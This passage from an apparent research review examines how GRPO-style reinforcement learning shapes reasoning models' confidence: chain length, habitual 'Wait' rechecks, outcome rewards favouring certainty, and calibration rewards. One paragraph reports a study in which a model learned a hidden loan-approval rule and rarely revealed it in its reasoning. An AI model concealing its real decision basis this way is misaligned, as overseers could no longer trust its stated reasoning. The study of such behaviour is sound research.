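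The starting points also differ. The short-chain models began with very high confidence and very low recall, so their confidence could fall much further than it could rise, while Gemini 2.5 Flash began only 6% above the experts. One study also measures the model's estimate of how sure the experts were, and the other measures how sure the model is of its own list. Some of the contrast could come from this difference in readout, so a study that used one readout on both kinds of task would be more convincing.

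Even among factual questions, more reasoning made gpt-oss-20b less cautious and Grok-3 mini more cautious. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to change its confidence, but the direction of the change depends on the model and on whether the task lets it discover its mistakes.

### Separating longer chains from a changed model

Training can change confidence by making the model write more or by changing how confident it becomes at a given length. Let $g(L)$ be a model's overconfidence gap when its chains have length $L$. The total change from the old model to the new one is then

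$$g_{\text{new}}(L_{\text{new}}) - g_{\text{old}}(L_{\text{old}}) = \big[g_{\text{old}}(L_{\text{new}}) - g_{\text{old}}(L_{\text{old}})\big] + \big[g_{\text{new}}(L_{\text{new}}) - g_{\text{old}}(L_{\text{new}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of longer chains, and the second is the effect of the changed model. Suppose that before training a model writes 400 tokens and has a gap of 0.10, and after training it writes 1,600 tokens and has a gap of 0.25. If the old model has a gap of 0.16 when a researcher makes it write 1,600 tokens, then length accounts for 0.06 of the increase and the changed model for 0.09.

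The length explanation concerns only the first bracket. If that were the whole effect, reinforcement learning would determine how much the model writes, but the relation between length and confidence would already exist in the old model. Flawed inference would then better explain that relation, and training would give the flaw more text to act on. This is consistent with the results of He and colleagues, who found entrenchment in chat models that had not received a reasoning model's training. However, instruction tuning may have created the relation in those models.

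The available experiments don't measure the first bracket. The rise in the Gemini experiment came within the first 384 tokens of a range extending to 24,576. Ordinary GRPO changed the 7B model's chains by a thousand tokens or more, from a starting length of several thousand. A curve that is steep over the first few hundred tokens may be flat at those lengths. To measure the bracket, researchers would also have to force the old model to write longer chains than it normally does, and these may not resemble chains it would write on its own.

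A more specific test would compare models trained with and without the GRPO length bias, which should lengthen wrong answers in particular. On questions where longer chains raise confidence, the model trained with the bias should be more confident in its wrong answers. On tasks like listing every timetable, the extra text could instead lower confidence in those answers and make them easier to recognise. If the wrong answers differed in length but confidence stayed the same, the length explanation would lose most of its support.

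Liu and colleagues trained models with and without the bias, as did Mu and colleagues, but neither team compared the models' confidence. A new experiment would have to remove only the division by length, since Dr. GRPO also changes the weight of easy and hard questions. It should also avoid corrections that act directly on confidence, such as the method Wang and colleagues propose, which withholds credit from the steps in a correct response that the model gave the lowest probabilities. That method shortens responses, but it could also teach the model to write with more certainty at any length.

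## Reflection phrases that training reinforces

Reasoning models often arrive at an answer, write "Wait" or "let me check", and then go over it again. One version of the training explanation treats these phrases as habits that reward preserved because they occurred in correct responses. On this account, they don't show that the model's belief has changed. Someone reading the chain of thought would see confidence fall and recover, perhaps to a higher level than before, although the model was never going to change its answer.

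Researchers have good evidence that rechecking rarely changes an answer. It is much less clear that reward is the reason models do it.

### How often rechecking changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every place where a chain arrived at a candidate answer, and the researchers treated the text between two successive candidates as a reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marked candidates.

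More than 90% of the reflections left the current answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Rechecking can be useful even if it confirms most answers, since a flawless checker would confirm 90% of answers if 90% of them were right. Its value depends on how many wrong answers it catches. Suppose that 70 of 100 first answers are right, and that rechecking corrects three of the 30 wrong ones and leaves everything else alone. Of the 97 unchanged answers, 70 are right, so confirmation should raise a reader's confidence from 70% to about 72%. A judge or model that treats each passed recheck as strong evidence would greatly overstate that increase. The gains Kang and colleagues measured are net,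 however, so the models may have corrected more answers than this and spoiled some others.

The pattern also holds outside mathematics. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open 32-billion-parameter models on three sets of mathematics problems and two of multiple-choice questions. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer 4.7 to 8.6 times on average. The researchers kept only chains that finished within 32,768 tokens, which may have excluded some in which the model kept changing its answer.

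Kang and colleagues found that on easier problems, the first candidate answer appeared early and models spent more of the chain reflecting on it. If doubt caused rechecking, models should recheck most on hard problems. But results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that rechecking is not a fixed routine either. Chains with two distinct answers contained 11.2 to 16.8 proposals, about twice as many as chains with one distinct answer. A chain needs only one extra proposal to change its answer, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the model being less sure.

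Reflection also seems to do little where no single answer is correct. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test, explain why the failed ones broke the rules, and try again. The models repeated the same kind of fault on 97 of 120 failed questions. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the researchers attribute this mostly to the chance of success on another attempt. Models marketed for reasoning improved no more than the others. Because the researchers prompted the reflection, the study doesn't explain why models reflect unprompted.

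### Suppressing the words

If "Wait" is only a habit, a model should do about as well without it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) listed words that often signal reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe", and lowered their scores at each token choice so far that a model would almost never write them.

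On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the outputs of three reasoning models became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −2.67 and +6.00 points. Most of these changes are small, since one problem is worth 3.3 points on each 30-problem AIME set. The researchers counted a chain as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing, so some of the improvement may come from chains that now ended in time. Prompting the models to skip their thinking lowered accuracy far more, so the chain was clearly useful even though the reflection phrases in it mostly were not. Without it, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

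Suppression did more harm on some questions about images. On one such set, EMMA-mini, it shortened the outputs of the vision-language model Kimi-VL by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.75% to 27.50%.

A model can still check its work when the words are banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B noticed that one of its solutions to an equation was invalid and discarded it. The experiment shows that models can do without the words, but it does not show whether they need to check their work. It measured accuracy and length, not confidence. If the phrases cause the drift in the confidence a reader sees, a judge's confidence scores should change less along the chain of reasoning once the words are banned.

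### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Models can produce these phrases before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and counted self-reflections, which they detected with keywords and a language model. Nearly all the base models produced some, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. One of its responses included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." These reflections can be superficial, because a model trained on human writing will sometimes imitate a person having second thoughts.

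R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. The two models differ only in reinforcement learning, so the increase is good evidence that this training makes reflection phrases more common. Part of the increase may come from R1-Zero's longer responses, which have more room for these phrases.

Later training also seems to change what triggers the phrases. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's chains. They recorded the models' internal activity shortly before a passage of backtracking, where a chain abandons or revisits its work, and subtracted the average activity elsewhere. Adding this difference to a model's internal state while it writes is called steering.

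Ward and colleagues found that steering made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, even when they computed the steering vector from the base model's activity. Steering the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore already contained a signal that later training connected to backtracking. It is unclear what the signal represents, because it was present through much of the text and did not reliably coincide with backtracking. The study covered only one pair of models, and the reasoning model had learned by imitation.

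Imitation can pass on the habit of rechecking without the ability to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues took correct chains with many rechecks and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two chat models on each version, using the same number of tokens each time. Models trained on chains cut at the sixth candidate wrote longer chains and scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on chains cut at the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. The researchers suggest that the longer chains are better training material because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

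### What reward does to a phrase with no effect

The reward explanation depends on all the tokens in a response sharing one advantage. In the earlier group of eight responses, the four correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the four wrong ones −1. If three of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones contain a recheck, the advantages of those four responses sum to 3 − 1 = +2, while those of the four without a recheck sum to 1 − 3 = −2. The update then makes rechecking more likely, even if it did not contribute to the correct answers.

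That group could easily arise by chance, but so could its opposite. Suppose a recheck has no effect and four of the eight responses contain one. There are then 70 equally likely ways to distribute the rechecks. In 16 of them, three rechecks fall in correct responses and one in a wrong response. In another 16, one falls in a correct response and three in wrong ones, and the update makes rechecking less likely by the same amount, so the two effects cancel over many groups.

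The general rule comes from the exact policy gradient, the update that most directly increases expected reward. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes a phrase at a given point in a chain. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the response ends correctly if it does, and $q_0$ the chance if it doesn't. The average push on the phrase at that point is

$$\pi(1-\pi)(q_1 - q_0)$$

If the phrase does not affect the outcome, $q_1$ equals $q_0$ and the push is zero, even when the phrase tends to appear in better chains. For example, a model might write "let me check" only after it has reached an answer, and chains that reach an answer are right more often than chains that run out of space. But both probabilities start from the same point, after the answer, so the phrase gets no credit for the work before it.

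A zero push also means that nothing removes the phrase, so a habit from pretraining could survive reinforcement learning because it does no harm. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes a broader version of this argument, comparing parts of a chain of thought to vestigial organs, which remain after they stop being useful. Training keeps patterns that once accompanied high reward, and nothing pushes the model to drop them if it later learns to answer without them.

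The post draws on *Do models say what they learn?*, in which researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a chat model a hidden rule for loan applications, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning. The trained model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it reasoned first. When forced to give a recommendation immediately, it followed the rule in 73.6% of cases under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. The post concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and that the unfamiliar format caused the drop. That may be right, but if half of the applications called for approval, guessing would score 50%, and the model would have lost between about a third and a half of its advantage over guessing when it could not reason first.

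Another result from the loan experiment is more relevant to reflection phrases. The model usually came to mention an attribute more often if mentioning it was correlated with correct decisions before training, and less often if it was correlated with wrong ones. The post cites this to support the idea that reward reinforces whatever accompanies success. But mentioning an attribute can also change the decision. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with negative income, a model that mentions income will probably follow common sense and get the answer wrong. In that case $q_1$ is lower than $q_0$, and the exact policy gradient would also make the model mention income less.

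A commenter on the post objects that a length penalty would remove most useless text, and the post's author agrees. The commenter says R1 had no such penalty. In other models, the limit on response length may have the same effect.

### What could make the phrases more common

R1-Zero reflects more than its base model, and the survival of useless phrases through training can't explain that increase. If a phrase doesn't affect reward, training updates to its probability average zero, so something has to make that average positive for the phrase to become more common.

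Sampling noise can make a phrase more common in a single training run, since updates come from limited numbers of responses, but it is just as likely to make the phrase rarer. The models in the study by Kang and colleagues came from several developers and all of them rechecked heavily, so noise is a poor explanation, even allowing for the four that learned from another model's chains.

A biased update is a more promising explanation, and researchers can test for one by replacing the reward with a coin flip. No phrase can then affect the reward, so a change that appears consistently across runs must come from the training method. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines clipping, the safeguard in GRPO that limits how much each token's probability can change in one update. Clipping lets tokens that are already likely gain more probability per update. If the limit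 is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting bias and conclude that the bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. They also find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same fall in entropy under random rewards in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo model families. So training can make a model more certain of its next word without giving it any information about which answers are right.

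Researchers dispute whether random rewards can strengthen a particular habit, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the question open. It reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for real rewards. One explanation is that clipping strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, a habit that would closely parallel a reflection phrase. Another is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on newer problems.

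GRPO's division by response length also biases training toward short correct answers and long wrong ones, so it could either increase or decrease rechecking.

The best-supported possibility is that rechecking helps a little. Kang and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points from everything after the first candidate answer. Suppose that a recheck raises the chance of success from 70% to 72% and that the model writes one half the time. The average push toward rechecking is then 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, which is small but always in the same direction, while noise averages out. The outcome reward also doesn't penalize length, so a model can learn to use thousands of tokens for a gain of two points. This helps explain why such a large share of tokens comes after the first answer.

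Spillover between problems could explain the rest. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so if rechecking helps on hard problems, training may also make it more common on easy ones, where the first answer was nearly always right. The finding that models reflect more on easier problems fits this explanation, but it is indirect evidence. A direct test would be to train a model only on hard problems and count its rechecks on easy ones before and after.

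One finding seems to contradict the idea that rechecks gain credit by appearing in correct responses. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, analysed 960 chains from a small reasoning model on AIME problems. Among chains of similar length, the wrong ones recomputed the same numbers more often and contained somewhat more contradictions. If this also held among responses to the same question, GRPO would reduce such behaviour. But the comparison mixes problems of different difficulty, and a model may recompute more on problems it is likely to get wrong.

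Lee and colleagues also changed how training assigns credit. They split each chain at its candidate answers, rewarded the segments that led to a correct candidate, and penalised those that led to a wrong one. They gave less credit each time the model confirmed the same correct answer, because full credit for every confirmation would encourage overthinking. Combined with Dr. GRPO, the method raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 58.13% to 59.45%. This is only weak evidence that uniform credit had been reinforcing useless rechecks. The method also gives partial reward to chains that found the right answer and then lost it, and removing that part hurt performance most.

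### Whether written doubt matches the model's belief

The script explanation predicts that confidence readouts based on the text will move while those that bypass its wording stay still.

| Readout | If "Wait" is a script | If "Wait" expresses real doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judged confidence | Falls at "Wait" and recovers | Falls, and recovers only if the check succeeds |
| Stated confidence | Follows the wording of the chain | Falls with the model's belief |
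| Forced answers | Stay the same | Become more divided |
| Probe of the model's internal state | Stays the same | Falls |

A fall in judged or stated confidence fits both explanations, so only forced answers and probes can tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues inserted vague doubts after correct answers and found little effect on forced answers, as expected if such phrases are a learned script. However, the researchers, not the model, wrote those doubts.

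*Reasoning Theater* examines doubts that models wrote unprompted and compares three ways to predict a model's final answer, which are forced answers, probes, and a judge that reads the text. On the fairly easy questions of MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, forced answers and probes revealed DeepSeek-R1's final choice long before the judge could infer it. In one case the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the three methods improved together.

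The probes also show that some of R1's reflection tracks its uncertainty and some appears without it. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, R1's probe stayed at 90% confidence or above throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract states that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift, but they still occurred about half as often in responses where the model's internal confidence stayed high as in the rest.

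The timing of the phrases is harder to explain. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, the reflections seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially when the researchers changed the window or the definition of a shift.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence causally affects its use of reflection phrases. At each point where a model proposed an answer, they prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then computed the difference in internal activity between high and low ratings. Steering toward high confidence lowered the probability that the next token would be a word such as "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering toward low confidence raised it by 36 to 42 points. When the researchers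 kept steering from a proposal in the middle of the chain, the models made about four fewer proposals when steered toward high confidence and about five more when steered toward low confidence, with little loss of accuracy.

So an internal signal related to confidence can control whether these models recheck. The relationship was much weaker in ordinary chains, where stated confidence and settling on an answer had a correlation of 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a chain, for which the highest possible value was a little under 0.6. Whether a model writes "Wait" must therefore depend in large part on something other than the confidence it reports, and habit may be one such factor.

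Scripted doubt would also distort the Martingale Score. Suppose a judge's reading falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when a model writes "Wait", then returns to 0.8 after the recheck more than nine times out of ten. Because the recovery is predictable, the readings would drift even if the model's belief stayed fixed. Like random measurement error, these swings would push the slope down, so heavy rechecking could make a reasoning model seem less entrenched than it is. If the judge scored the rechecks in R1's chains, this may explain part of the difference between R1's and V3's slopes.

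## Rewards for settling on one answer

Longer chains and habitual rechecking would change a model's confidence as side effects of training, but the outcome reward could also raise it directly. A model that can't tell which of two answers is right gets more reward by always giving the same one than by dividing its responses between them.

### Why an outcome reward favours certainty

Suppose a model meets 1,000 questions that look alike to it, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is right on 600 of them and B on the other 400, and the model has no way to tell the two groups apart. Its calibrated belief in A is therefore 0.6. If it also answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its chance of being right is

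$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. If the model answers A with probability $x$, its expected reward is $0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$. This increases with $x$, so the expected reward is highest at $x = 1$.

Training moves the model in the same direction. By the policy gradient formula used earlier for reflection phrases, the average push toward answering A is $x(1-x)(0.6-0.4)$, which is 0.048 when $x$ is 0.6 and about 0.002 when $x$ is 0.99. The push weakens as the model becomes more certain but stays positive, so with enough training $x$ approaches 1, although A is still right on only 60% of the questions. A training method that also rewards varied output would stop $x$ short of 1.

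*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof of a stronger claim, that without such a bonus the best policy puts all its probability on a single chain of thought. This goes too far, because if two different chains both reach the right answer, a model that splits its responses evenly between them also earns the full reward. The outcome reward favours settling on one answer, but not on one way of reaching it.

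### The best answer and the best estimate

Now suppose the model has to report a probability $q$ that A is right, and its reward is 1 minus the squared error of that report. Its expected reward is

$$1 - 0.6(1-q)^2 - 0.4q^2 = 0.76 - (q-0.6)^2$$

The best report is 0.6, which earns 0.76 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.6. Given the same information, the model should therefore always answer A and report 0.6. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient has a 60% chance of one illness and a 40% chance of another, and can treat only one, will treat the more likely illness in every such case, even though she isn't certain of the diagnosis.

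Squaring the error matters because if the reward were 1 minus the plain distance between the report and the outcome, a report of 0.6 would earn 0.52 on average and a report of 1 would earn 0.6, the same figures as for choosing an answer. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability always gets the best expected score, as it does with the Brier score but not with plain distance.

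A sharpened answer distribution can therefore be optimal but poorly reflect the model's beliefs. Token confidence on the answer and agreement among forced answers both measure that distribution. After enough training, both would be near 1 on all 1,000 questions. The model gets 600 of them right, so a researcher would find an overconfidence gap of about 0.4, even though the model could still contain the information that A is right only 60% of the time.

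Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found information of this kind in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. They trained a probe on the model's internal state just before it gave its answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a factual set that they had not used to train the probe, the error was 0.014 for the probe and 0.529 for stated confidence. Xi and colleagues also cite a study that found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right, so stated confidence, too, may partly reflect how the model intends to act.

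The probe was trained on thousands of questions with known answers, so its success shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model uses it as a belief. The information was also incomplete. In a separate multiple-choice test, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and the probe's average confidence in those answers was 0.67.

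### Confidence during GRPO training

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on mathematics problems using ordinary GRPO. Average token confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance across responses fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They define this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. But 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each would give a product of about two in a billion, so the reported figures are probably averages per token. If so, the figures measure the model's certainty about the next token more than its certainty about the answer.

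The researchers conclude that training made calibration worse, but their results, averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems, depend on how confidence is measured. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
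|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Error from overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Ranking score | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Overconfidence rose in token confidence and fell in stated confidence. The total calibration error fell in both, because accuracy improved by about 11 points.

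Some of the published figures also conflict. The error from overconfidence is supposed to be the part of the total error that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it can't be larger than the total. For token confidence, it is. The researchers may have averaged it over the overconfident answers alone, in which case it could rise because mildly overconfident answers had left that group. An average confidence of 0.98 with 60.4% accuracy would also imply a total error of at least 0.376, so the training curve and the table must come from different measurements.

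The ranking scores are clearer, since they fell under both readouts. After training, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. We would expect something like this from the 1,000-question example, because if a model is nearly certain on every question, its confidence carries little information about any one of them. The two versions of the model differed only in GRPO, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can damage confidence. However, the starting model had already been through its developer's own training.

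### Dividing by the standard deviation

The training algorithm can also produce overconfidence even when the reward is sound. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events that depend on chance, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. GRPO made the forecasts extremely overconfident because it divides by the group's standard deviation when computing the advantage.

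Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Half the responses in a group forecast 0.7, which is correct, and the other half forecast 0.9. The reward is the negative squared error. All the responses face the same outcome, so there are two cases:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Reward for forecasting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.04 | 0.16 |
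| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 |

The bold forecast has an advantage of 0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't. Without the division, its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly makes it less likely. The division scales both the gain and the loss to size 1. The average is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes the bold forecast more likely.

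The same happens when the group's forecasts are 0.9 and 0.99, so the forecasts keep moving toward certainty. Bereket and Leskovec give the general form. For a forecast that earns $r_1$ if the event happens and $r_0$ if it does not, GRPO's average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(r_1-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,(r_0-\mu_0)}{\sigma_0}$$

where $p$ is the true probability of the event, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards under each outcome. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the division does no harm. Once the forecasts gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong. More confident forecasts then widen the difference further.

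Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three methods that leave out this division. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. The third is GRPO without the division. They first used a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities for questions from 20 categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO pushed the forecasts to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5.

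They then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a group of others, using results from real cell experiments. They removed the division by response length from every run, so it can't explain the differences. These are the expected calibration errors:

| Method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
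| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy was almost identical for all four methods, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls. All four used the same reward, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the overconfidence came from the algorithm. In the simulations, limiting the size of each update made no systematic difference to calibration.

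This flaw can't explain why ordinary right-or-wrong rewards make a model settle on an answer. If five of eight responses say A and three say B, the rewards have the same standard deviation whether A or B is right. The division therefore scales the rewards equally in both cases and doesn't push the model toward certainty. It becomes harmful when the model earns reward for the probability it reports, as in training meant to improve calibration.

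### How GRPO can spoil the ranking of answers

Removing the division doesn't protect every kind of calibration. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used this corrected form of GRPO to train mathematics models. Accuracy rose, but the models became steadily worse at giving right responses higher confidence than wrong ones to the same question. They measured confidence as the average log probability per token over the whole response.

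Wang and colleagues' theory compares pairs of responses to the same question. Take one right and one wrong response, and let $t$ be the average log probability per token of the right response minus that of the wrong one. A positive $t$ means the model ranks the pair correctly. They show that GRPO's update is the same as one that raises the average of $t$ over all pairs, but a higher average doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

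Suppose two pairs have values of 1 and 0.1, so the model ranks both correctly. After an update, the values are 3 and −0.5. The average has risen from 0.55 to 1.25, but the model now ranks the second pair wrongly. The update improves GRPO's objective because the large gain on the easy pair outweighs the small loss on the hard one.

The researchers replace $t$ with the penalty $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is steep for wrongly ranked pairs and nearly flat for pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin. In the example, the total penalty rises from 0.96 to 1.02, so the update counts as harmful. Training with this penalty improved the ranking by up to 15% over GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. The method also ignores some responses whose probability under the original model was suspiciously low or high for their outcome, so the new penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

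The proof shows that GRPO can spoil the ranking, not that it must. Wang and colleagues suggest it did so because it overfits easy examples and makes the model more certain of right and wrong responses alike. Their measure covers every token in the response, so much of it may reflect how predictable the wording is rather than how sure the model is of its answer.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

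If the outcome reward causes overconfidence, a reward that also scores confidence should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

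To see why this reward favours both accuracy and calibration, take any answer with probability $p$ of being right. The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$, and the average squared error is smallest when $q = p$, so the model should state its true chance of success. The average squared error is then $p(1-p)$, and the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the 1,000-question example, it should always answer A and state 0.6.

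Without the correctness term, a model could avoid any squared-error penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty has the same problem even with the correctness term. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues started from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one copy with the ordinary outcome reward and one with RLCR. Both used a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two passages, and the researchers removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other question sets:

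| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy as ordinary training (72.7% and 72.9%).

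The ordinary model's errors of 0.37 and 0.46 equal one minus its accuracy, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Its ranking score was 0.50, no better than chance. The training never scored stated confidence, so the saturation was a side effect. But the base model was already very overconfident. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, it stated about 0.93 on average, and ordinary training raised that to about 1. Part of this rise could come from how the researchers measured confidence. They prompted the base model to include a confidence in its response, but read the trained model's confidence by adding an unfinished sentence after its answer.

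These results support a limited version of the training explanation. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward seems to have made the stated confidence uniform, but most of the excess confidence was there before that training began. Changing the reward had a large effect. RLCR also asks the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number, and the researchers tested that part separately. On HotpotQA, the discussion lowered the ordinary model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without it.

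Ma and colleagues tested the RLCR reward on Qwen3-8B. It reduced the error of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 across the five mathematics sets, while accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary GRPO. The drop in accuracy was larger on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%, or about two problems out of 30.

They attribute the drawback to a conflict between the two goals during training. If an overconfident model's more confident chains are also more often right, an update that lowers its average confidence makes some correct chains less likely. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible model rather than the training process.

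Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. Their method reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. The calibration reward uses the plain distance between the stated confidence and a target, which would favour extreme reports if the target were only the outcome of one response. They therefore blend the share of correct responses in the group into the target. If five of eight responses are right, that share pulls the target toward 0.625. Without the share, the calibration error rose only to 0.138, so this problem was small, at least over about 120 training steps.

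### A similar reward with no effect

Xi and colleagues also tried a reward like RLCR's, training the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions. None of their GRPO configurations changed the stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Calibration error varied between 0.12 and 0.22 and did not fall steadily. The researchers say they tuned these runs only lightly, so the result shows that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting but doesn't show that this kind of reward can't produce it.

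A weak training signal is one possible cause. At a stated confidence of 0.92, the reward is 0.994 for a right answer and −0.846 for a wrong one, a difference of 1.84. If the model is right about 76% of the time, lowering every stated confidence to 0.76 would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Differences in correctness could easily obscure this gain. GRPO also can reinforce only confidence values that the model sometimes writes, so it has little to compare if the model nearly always writes something near 0.92.

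The type of question may matter as well. Damani and colleagues removed passages that the model needed, so it could see when it lacked information, whereas a trivia question contains no such clue. If Xi and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation in their runs, it would have pushed confidence up while the new reward pushed it down. Ma and colleagues used this reward to change the confidence of another instruction-tuned model, so instruction tuning alone can't explain the failure.

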